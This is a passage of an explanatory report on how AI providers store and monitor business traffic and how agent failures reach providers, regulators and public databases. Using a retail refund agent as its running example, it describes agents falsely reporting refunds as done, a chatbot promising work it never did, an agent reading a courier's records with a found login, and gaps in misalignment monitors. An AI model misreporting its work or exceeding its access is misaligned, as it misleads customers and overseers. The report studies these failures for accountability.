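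### Business terms at four companies

The main providers do not train on business customers' API data by default. OpenAI uses it only if the customer opts in. Anthropic's *API and data retention* requires the customer's express permission before training on retained data. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* requires the customer's prior permission or instruction. AWS, which hosts other companies' models on Amazon Bedrock, says it never uses inputs or outputs to train base models.

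The companies differ more in what they store and who may read it.

| Service | Storage on standard terms | Human review | Ways to reduce storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days on most endpoints | None under zero data retention, with exceptions | Zero data retention or a similar control, with OpenAI's approval |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days for most models and at least 30 for the most capable; up to two years for flagged content | A small group of approved reviewers, for example when software flags content | Zero data retention, with Anthropic's approval and limits on the most capable models |
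| Google Cloud | Flagged prompts for up to 90 days | Authorised employees may assess flagged prompts | Opt-out on request |
| Amazon Bedrock | From nothing to all traffic for 30 days, depending on the model | AWS staff, for models whose provider requires it | Account or project settings, where the model permits them |

Anthropic's pages give different accounts of its standard storage. In *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company promises to delete API inputs and outputs within 30 days, but its technical documentation says that it doesn't retain conversation content by default. Both sources allow exceptions. The main one is for the models that *Covered Models* lists as Anthropic's most capable, including Claude Fable 5.2, which require at least 30 days of storage.

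Google's 90-day rule applies at least to models that it has not designated as frontier or advanced AI. According to Google, one version of the terms exempted customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement from this logging. Google turns prompt logging off by default for other companies' models on its platform.

A cloud host can keep conversations from reaching the model provider. If the retailer runs Claude through Bedrock, AWS may store the conversation, but Anthropic does not receive it. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores all traffic for Fable 5 and 5.1 for 30 days, and its staff may review traffic that a classifier flags. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS stores only flagged traffic. AWS's *Data retention* gives Claude Opus 4.8 as an example of a model for which AWS stores nothing.

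These terms can change quickly. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reported that customers had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, where people could review them. By November, AWS had reclassified that setting as "legacy" and no longer shared content with any model provider. In April, AWS had also reserved the right to share classifier metrics with providers, but the later abuse-detection page for its European cloud does not mention this.

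Which company holds the data also depends on the service. Claude Platform on AWS follows Anthropic's retention policy, and Anthropic handles the stored data, while on Bedrock the data stays with AWS. Anthropic could therefore hold the evidence of a false refund at one retailer and AWS at another, even if both retailers use the same model through AWS.

### What zero data retention removes

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider does not keep prompts or responses after returning the response. A deployer that reported the kettle conversation by its request number would also have to attach the text, because the provider would have no copy to look up. Even on standard terms, a deployer that took 60 days to discover a failure would usually have the same problem.

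Zero data retention (ZDR) does not cover features that need storage, such as OpenAI's Conversations API, which keeps data until the customer deletes it, or Anthropic's batch processing, which keeps data for 29 days. Even under ZDR, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may keep flagged content for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review. After written notice, it can also withdraw ZDR from particular customers for particular models to investigate severe risks, and its staff may then read flagged content.

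ZDR also makes some misuse harder to detect. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different prompts, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. Each prompt might look harmless, so detecting the attack would require comparing stored requests. Similarly, a false refund looks like an accident until someone compares it with 99 others that have the same payment error, which suggests a common cause.

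OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed ways to compare requests without holding the text themselves. Anthropic initially required 30-day storage for Fable 5. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems analyse related conversations kept in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer receives the full alert and can choose to share more. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' approaches, which have since become more similar.

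Anthropic announced a similar system in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that keeps the logs in the customer's own cloud account and sends flags directly to the customer. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026 and offered eligible customers ZDR in the meantime. If these systems work as described, deployers will learn more about what happens in their applications. Providers will be able to detect some patterns that ZDR would have hidden, but they will depend on customers to explain them.

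### What providers can detect

Providers mostly monitor for misuse by customers, not mistakes by models. Anthropic's planned system, for example, is meant to detect attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. AWS has described classifiers for harmful content, such as incitement to violence. Like the content filters in guardrails, these systems would not flag a politely worded mistake about a refund.

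OpenAI has a newer system that does look for mistakes by agents. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* says the system covers the company's Astra models and can stop a conversation if the agent may have misinterpreted its instructions while accessing or transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. The system reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions, according to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, so it uses evidence that deployers often lack.

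The system probably would not flag the kettle case, in which the agent exposed no data and destroyed nothing. It might flag an agent that looked up other customers' orders, but it works asynchronously, so the agent may have finished the lookup before the system stops the conversation. OpenAI warns that the system can miss problems and flag legitimate activity, but gives no rate for either.

Coverage depends on how the retailer's programmers call the model. The system excludes requests through the Chat Completions API. It covers requests through the Responses API, but can stop a conversation only if the application preserves context in certain ways. According to the developer documentation, other Responses API requests only trigger alerts, but the help page does not list these requests as monitored.

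An alert reaches the deployer only if somebody has set up a webhook (an address to which OpenAI sends notifications) for that project. The notification contains an identifier, which the deployer's software must use to fetch the alert. The alert may give a category of concern, but under zero data retention (ZDR) the reason can be blank. OpenAI tells customers to compare the alert with their own tool records, which show what the agent did.

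Providers can also search large numbers of stored conversations for problems nobody has thought to define. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with ChatGPT. LLM judges look for conversations in which the user became more frustrated or upset, then assess whether the model did something wrong that might have caused it. Other models group the cases by theme. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

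In one case, which resembles a false success, ChatGPT repeatedly said it would work on a task in the background and gave delivery times. The user waited for hours before the chatbot said it could not do the work. The search that found this case did not need a rule for that failure, unlike most of the checks in the studies of running systems.

But the search excludes most business traffic. OpenAI analysed only conversations from users whose settings allowed it to use their data to improve its models, and API customers are excluded unless they opt in. The method also relies on users reacting during the conversation, which the customer with the kettle did not do. The study shows that a provider can find new kinds of failure, but Sheahan does not report how common any of them were.

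### Voluntary reports

A deployer can tell its provider about a failure through a support ticket, an account manager or a feedback form, or by opting in to share its data. A useful report would include the exact model version, the messages, the tool result and what should have happened. A thumbs-down from the retailer's customer goes into the retailer's monitoring tool, and the provider doesn't see it unless the retailer sends it on.

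Providers contact customers mostly about suspected abuse. Google may ask a customer to explain flagged prompts and can suspend access if the customer does not address the problem. AWS sends similar requests to the email address on the account. Google makes customers responsible for monitoring their own applications and asks them to report security incidents "as necessary". A false refund is not obviously a security incident, so a retailer could reasonably conclude that it has not been asked to report one.

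No public figures appear to show how often any of these channels carries a report about a model's behaviour, or how often such a report leads a provider to change a model. In the published incidents, Lemkin reached Replit through social media and Crane contacted Railway's chief executive directly, but neither case shows what would happen to a routine ticket about a £45 refund.

### What tool vendors hold and publish

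The vendor of a hosted monitoring tool may have better evidence than the model provider, because it can store the payment error, the reply and the judge's verdict together. It may also hold traces from many deployers that use the same model. If the deployer runs an open-source tool such as Langfuse on its own servers, the vendor need not receive any traces. A deployer that uses a hosted tool can also mask parts of its traces so that the vendor doesn't receive them.

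A deployer's zero data retention (ZDR) agreement with its model provider does not bind its tool vendor. Anthropic can export telemetry in OpenTelemetry's format to a service that the deployer chooses, where that service's retention and access rules apply. A retailer could pay for a model under ZDR and still have a year of customer conversations stored in a tool vendor's hosted dashboard. The retailer's contract with that vendor determines who can read the conversations and whether the vendor can analyse them in aggregate.

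Datadog's report on model calls shows that at least one vendor analyses telemetry across customers, but the report counts technical errors. The LangChain and Grafana Labs surveys cover adoption. None of these publications gives failure rates by model and kind of behaviour, such as how often each model falsely claims to have completed a refund, and no other vendor appears to have released such figures.

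The closest public equivalent is academic research by Advani, which measured false success by model using simulated customers. Simulation avoided the privacy problem but left open how the same models behave with real customers. Vendors also have a technical reason for caution, because their customers write their own rubrics. A "task completed" score may measure whether a refund went out at one retailer and whether the customer stopped asking at another.

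A vendor might also worry that publishing failure rates would upset its customers or the model providers it does business with. This is a guess, since no vendor has given it as a reason.

### Why deployers keep findings to themselves

Confidentiality is the best-documented reason businesses may not send failure reports to model providers and tool vendors. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers about data storage and found that many, especially in regulated industries, had strict rules on who could see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Customers also said that having another company handle sensitive data could require them to notify all their own customers and update contracts. Anthropic published these findings to promote a product, and they concern routine storage rather than failure reports. But the same duties would apply to an employee who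 wanted to attach a customer's conversation to a support ticket.

The retailer has other reasons not to report the problem, though nobody appears to have measured how much each one matters. A written report that its agent misled customers could become evidence against the retailer if one of them sued. Preparing the report would take an engineer's time, and much of the benefit would go to other businesses, including competitors. The retailer could protect its own customers sooner by adding the fixed message for failed refund calls, and would then have little reason to report the original problem.

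The retailer may also be unsure whether the fault lies in the model, the agent's instructions or the wording of the refund function's error message. An engineer who suspects the company's own code may not want to send the provider a complaint that it could answer by blaming that code. But the provider could better judge the cause if several deployers with different code reported the same failure.

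### What shared summaries could add

The earlier arithmetic shows why pooling would help. At 100 false refunds a month, with 5% of conversations scored, a sensitivity of 0.20 and a tenth of alerts read, the retailer's reviewers had a 9.5% chance of seeing at least one. Suppose 50 similar retailers use the same model. Across all of them, reviewers would see about five cases a month, and the chance that at least one reviewer sees a case would be

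1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 99.3%

If about five retailers kept their failure records to themselves, each would see what looked like an isolated mistake. If they sent the provider or a tool vendor the model name, the type of failure and a count, without any customer's words, somebody could recognise a pattern within a month.

Such counts could reveal that a problem exists but would be a poor basis for ranking models. Suppose model A fails in 1% of refund conversations and 0.1% of conversations about opening hours, while model B fails twice as often at both. If 90% of A's conversations are about refunds and 90% of B's are about opening hours, the pooled failure rates are 0.91% for A and 0.38% for B. B looks better, despite being worse at both tasks, because most of its conversations are about the easier one. Separating the figures by task would fix this only if deployers agreed on what the tasks were.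 A judge that is more accurate for some models than others, as in Fiedler's tests, could distort the ranking further.

Removing names does not always make a summary anonymous. A report of false refunds on kettles during a payment outage on a given afternoon could identify the retailer to anyone who knew about the outage. Leaving out the product and the date would protect the retailer but remove clues to the cause. A vendor could instead add random noise to the totals. But hiding whether one retailer took part would require noise roughly as large as the biggest count one retailer could contribute, which could easily obscure a total of five.

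OpenAI's Private Safety Processing already transmits a category and a severity without the conversation. The same format could in principle include a category for false success. The provider would then learn that the failure was happening, but an engineer would still need an example to work out why.

The retailer could give the provider an example of the failure without disclosing a real conversation. It could invent a customer and an order, reproduce the payment error and replay the exchange until the agent made a false claim about the refund. In the earlier example, the agent made such claims in 80 of 20,000 conversations with a failed refund call, or 0.4%. At that rate, the retailer would need about 750 replays for a 95% chance of at least one false claim. It should tell the provider how many replays it took.

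## When a finding reaches a regulator or public database

A retailer that doesn't tell its model provider about a false refund usually doesn't have to tell regulators either. The AI incident laws passed by the EU, California and New York mostly cover high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and developers of the most powerful models, not ordinary customer-service agents.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

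The AI Act uses "provider" for both model providers and system providers. A system provider develops a complete application, or has one developed, and sells it or uses it under its own name. A retailer that builds its own refund agent is therefore both a system provider and a deployer.

Most of the Act's monitoring duties apply only to high-risk systems. These are used for the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and law enforcement, or form part of the regulated products in Annex I, such as medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a chatbot only has to meet transparency rules, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI. Most other systems face no requirements. When the Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that systems with no requirements would make up 85% of AI systems.

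| Article | Who must act | Duty | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and pass on risks and serious incidents | The system provider first, then the authorities |
| 72 | Provider of a high-risk system | Collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life | The system provider itself |
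| 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Report serious incidents | The national market surveillance authority or the EU's AI Office |
| 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Track, document and report serious incidents | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

Suppose the retailer buys a tool that screens job applicants, which is a high-risk use. Under Article 26, the retailer would have to monitor the tool according to the vendor's instructions. If it had reason to think the tool posed a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it would have to tell the vendor and the authority and stop using the tool. If it identified a serious incident, it would have to inform the vendor immediately. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains that, under the Commission's draft guidance, the duty to report passes to the deployer if the vendor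 cannot be reached or does not answer within 24 hours.

The six-month rule would preserve evidence that a deployer might otherwise delete after 30 days. But it covers only logs under the deployer's control. For most systems, the Act describes what logs should be useful for but doesn't list the fields they must contain, so it is unclear whether a trace without message text would be enough.

Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models whether or not the deployer's use is high-risk, so it could apply to the model behind a refund agent that is not itself high-risk. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, describes a voluntary code of practice under which providers of these models commit to set up incident-tracking processes before an incident occurs. Deployers have no matching duty to send these providers evidence.

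### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49), reproduced in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
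- serious harm to property or the environment

The system provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the latest dates:

| Event | Latest report after the company becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Critical infrastructure disruption, or a "widespread infringement" that harms consumers in several countries | 2 days |

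A company can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. An engineer who rewrote the screening tool's prompt on the afternoon of an incident could breach this rule even if they meant well.

The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately. Article 73 does not require anyone to publish the report.

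The definition leaves much to judgement. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies the difficulty of applying the threshold uniformly as a key problem. For example, a wrongly rejected job application might result from a chance error or from unlawful discrimination, and a single trace will rarely show which.

The deadlines also depend on when a company becomes aware of an incident. A company that reads its alerts faces a deadline sooner than one that ignores them, and a company that never discovers an incident may never face one. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had documented its agent's intrusion by 12 August but did not email the Australian agency until 10 September. A 15-day limit, had one applied, would have required a report by 27 August, but it would not have made OpenAI find the evidence any sooner. Articles 26 and 72 are meant to address this by requiring companies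 to look for incidents.

### What the Omnibus delayed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the high-risk rules. But as worded, it delays only one of the four articles in the first table.

| Provision | Postponed by the Omnibus? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3(49), the definition | No | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 55, systemic-risk models | No | 2 August 2025 |
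| Articles 72 and 73, system providers | No, on the wording | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 26, deployers | Yes | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |

The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Article 26. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so they apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date.

Official and specialist sources disagree about when these duties apply. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank (Latvijas Banka), gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for incident reporting as well. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* gives 2 August 2026 as the date Articles 72 and 73 start to apply to Annex I products, and describes the change as bringing those duties forward.

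Digital Policy Alert's reading fits the text better, but Latvijas Banka's may be closer to what happens in practice. Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, is also postponed, so it is unclear which systems Article 73 could cover before the postponed rules begin. The Omnibus also rewrote Article 111. On the most natural reading, high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules begin will fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. A screening tool launched in October 2026 could therefore stay outside the reporting rules for years if its vendor made no significant design changes. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

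The Commission's FAQ gives the new dates for high-risk rules but still says that the exemption covers systems placed on the market before 2 August 2026, the cut-off before the Omnibus.

Parts of the system for receiving reports were also unfinished in summer 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) found that only a limited number of member states had notified the Commission of their contact points, and that the final guidance on Article 73 had not appeared. Guidance on post-market monitoring plans under Article 72 is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III rules begin.

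### California and New York

The American laws apply mainly to companies that train the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows California's approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main duties fall on frontier developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

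SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. In New York, developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours.

California's definition covers four kinds of event:

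- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

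The last of these is a rare legal duty to report concealment, the kind of failure that monitoring tools are worst at detecting. But it applies to deception of the developer, so it would not cover an agent that misled a retailer or its customers.

An ordinary deployer has no duty to report incidents under either law. It may still report one voluntarily in California, where the Office of Emergency Services must also accept reports from the public. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymized annual summary, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

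### Medical devices

American medical device rules, which cover AI software that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates as a device, impose a broader reporting duty than the AI Act. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. Under the AI Act, a malfunction counts as a serious incident only if it leads to harm.

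Hospitals, the deployers in this case, must also report a death connected with a device to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days, and a serious injury to the manufacturer. The FDA publishes many device reports in a searchable database called MAUDE, so a problem found by a hospital can become public without a journalist or a lawsuit.

The EU's AI Act avoids requiring the same report twice. Under Article 73, providers of AI systems for medical devices need to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, because device law already covers the reporting of injuries. The same limit applies to Annex III systems from companies with equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example of a financial-services incident that would still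 need an AI Act report.

### Three findings under these rules

Suppose the retailer also sells in the EU and its monitoring finds three problems: the false refund on the kettle, a rise in the judge's error rate from 5% to 7%, and an agent that used a login it found in a file to read a courier company's delivery records. The table assumes that the postponed EU rules have taken effect.

| Finding | Incident report for the refund agent? | What could change the answer |
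|---|---|---|
| False refund | No | None of the AI laws above would treat a lost £45 as a serious incident |
| Two-point rise in errors | No | A high-risk use in which the errors caused a listed harm |
| Access to the courier's system | Not under the AI Act's high-risk rules | Personal data in the records, or serious harm linked to a systemic-risk model |

The retailer still owes the customer her £45, and consumer law may give her a claim if the agent misled her. But she would have to pursue it or complain to a regulator herself. Even 100 false refunds a month would not count as an Article 73 incident, because the agent is not a high-risk system.

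A small fall in the judge's specificity could produce the apparent rise in errors, so the retailer should have people label a sample first. If the figure came from the job-screening tool instead, the retailer might have to pass it to the vendor for post-market monitoring. The Commission's draft guidance treats a significant drop in accuracy as a possible malfunction, and 2B Advice's *Serious AI incidents* (2025) notes that "significant" leaves room for discretion. A malfunction alone does not have to be reported, because the duty depends on the harm. If the errors had unlawfully excluded older applicants, the vendor would probably have to report them, even if the average error rate had not changed.

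The courier case is the most serious of the three, but Article 73 does not cover it because the refund agent is classified as low-risk. Data protection law is more likely to apply. If the records contained personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would normally require the courier to notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. That duty falls on the company responsible for the data, which may not know that anything happened, while the retailer has the trace.

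The model provider might also have to report under Article 55 if the access caused serious harm and the model was in the systemic-risk category. Providers that have signed the code of practice have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. The provider might never learn of its model's involvement, because the AI Act does not require the retailer to disclose it to the provider.

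### Where public databases get their entries

Public databases collect many incidents that no law requires anyone to report. Anyone can submit an incident to the AI Incident Database, and its editors build entries from published accounts, mostly news stories. The OECD's monitor uses software to gather, group and classify news articles. Both are useful for finding examples, but neither receives a feed from deployers' monitoring tools.

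The Cursor and Replit entries both followed customers' public complaints. An entry could also begin with a monitoring alert if the company published an account of it, as Gradient Labs and Hugging Face did after their own monitoring detected a problem, although Hugging Face was the target and not the deployer. There appears to be no public count of how many entries in either database began this way. The number is probably small, because a company has to detect the problem, decide to disclose it and attract enough attention for someone to record it.

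Mandatory reports may not add much to these collections either. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the European Commission seeks to align its reports with the OECD's monitor and common reporting framework. A shared format would make incidents easier to compare across countries, but it would not make confidential reports public.

### Incident reports that include logs

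A news story about the kettle would report that a chatbot promised a refund that never arrived. It would probably not include whether the model had received the payment error, which an investigator would want to know first.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, 2025) notes that existing incident collections rely largely on public information, which leaves out sensitive evidence such as an agent's chain of thought or browsing history. The paper proposes giving investigators activity logs, documentation of the system, access to it, and details of the agent's tools. Some of this would go into the incident report, while developers and deployers would keep the rest and supply it on request.

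These records could help distinguish causes that look identical from outside. The kettle failure might come from the system, such as a model that handles tool errors badly. It might also come from the context, such as a refund function that rewords the error, or from the agent misunderstanding what it was told. The logs would show the rewording immediately. They would provide weaker evidence about the other two causes, particularly if the deployer could not see the model's reasoning.

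Privacy is the most obvious objection. A full trace can contain a customer's name, address and complaint, along with other people's data that the agent retrieved. Removing these details helps protect privacy but can destroy evidence, as it can in the deployer's own traces. Ezell and colleagues suggest supplying sensitive records only on request, which would expose fewer customers than attaching complete logs to every report.

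Cost is a more serious problem for small deployers. Storing the text of a million conversations a month is expensive, and someone has to find the relevant ones and explain them. A rule could limit this burden by requiring short initial reports and asking for full logs only after serious incidents. Regulators would then miss patterns of minor failures, unless deployers also submitted counts of them.

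Companies may also fear that a detailed report will be used against them in court. Aviation offers a partial answer. Pilots in the United States can report safety problems to a NASA programme that removes their names. If they report within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar programme for AI agents would have to decide whether a violation is unintentional when an agent breaks a rule that its deployer wrote down but never enforced.
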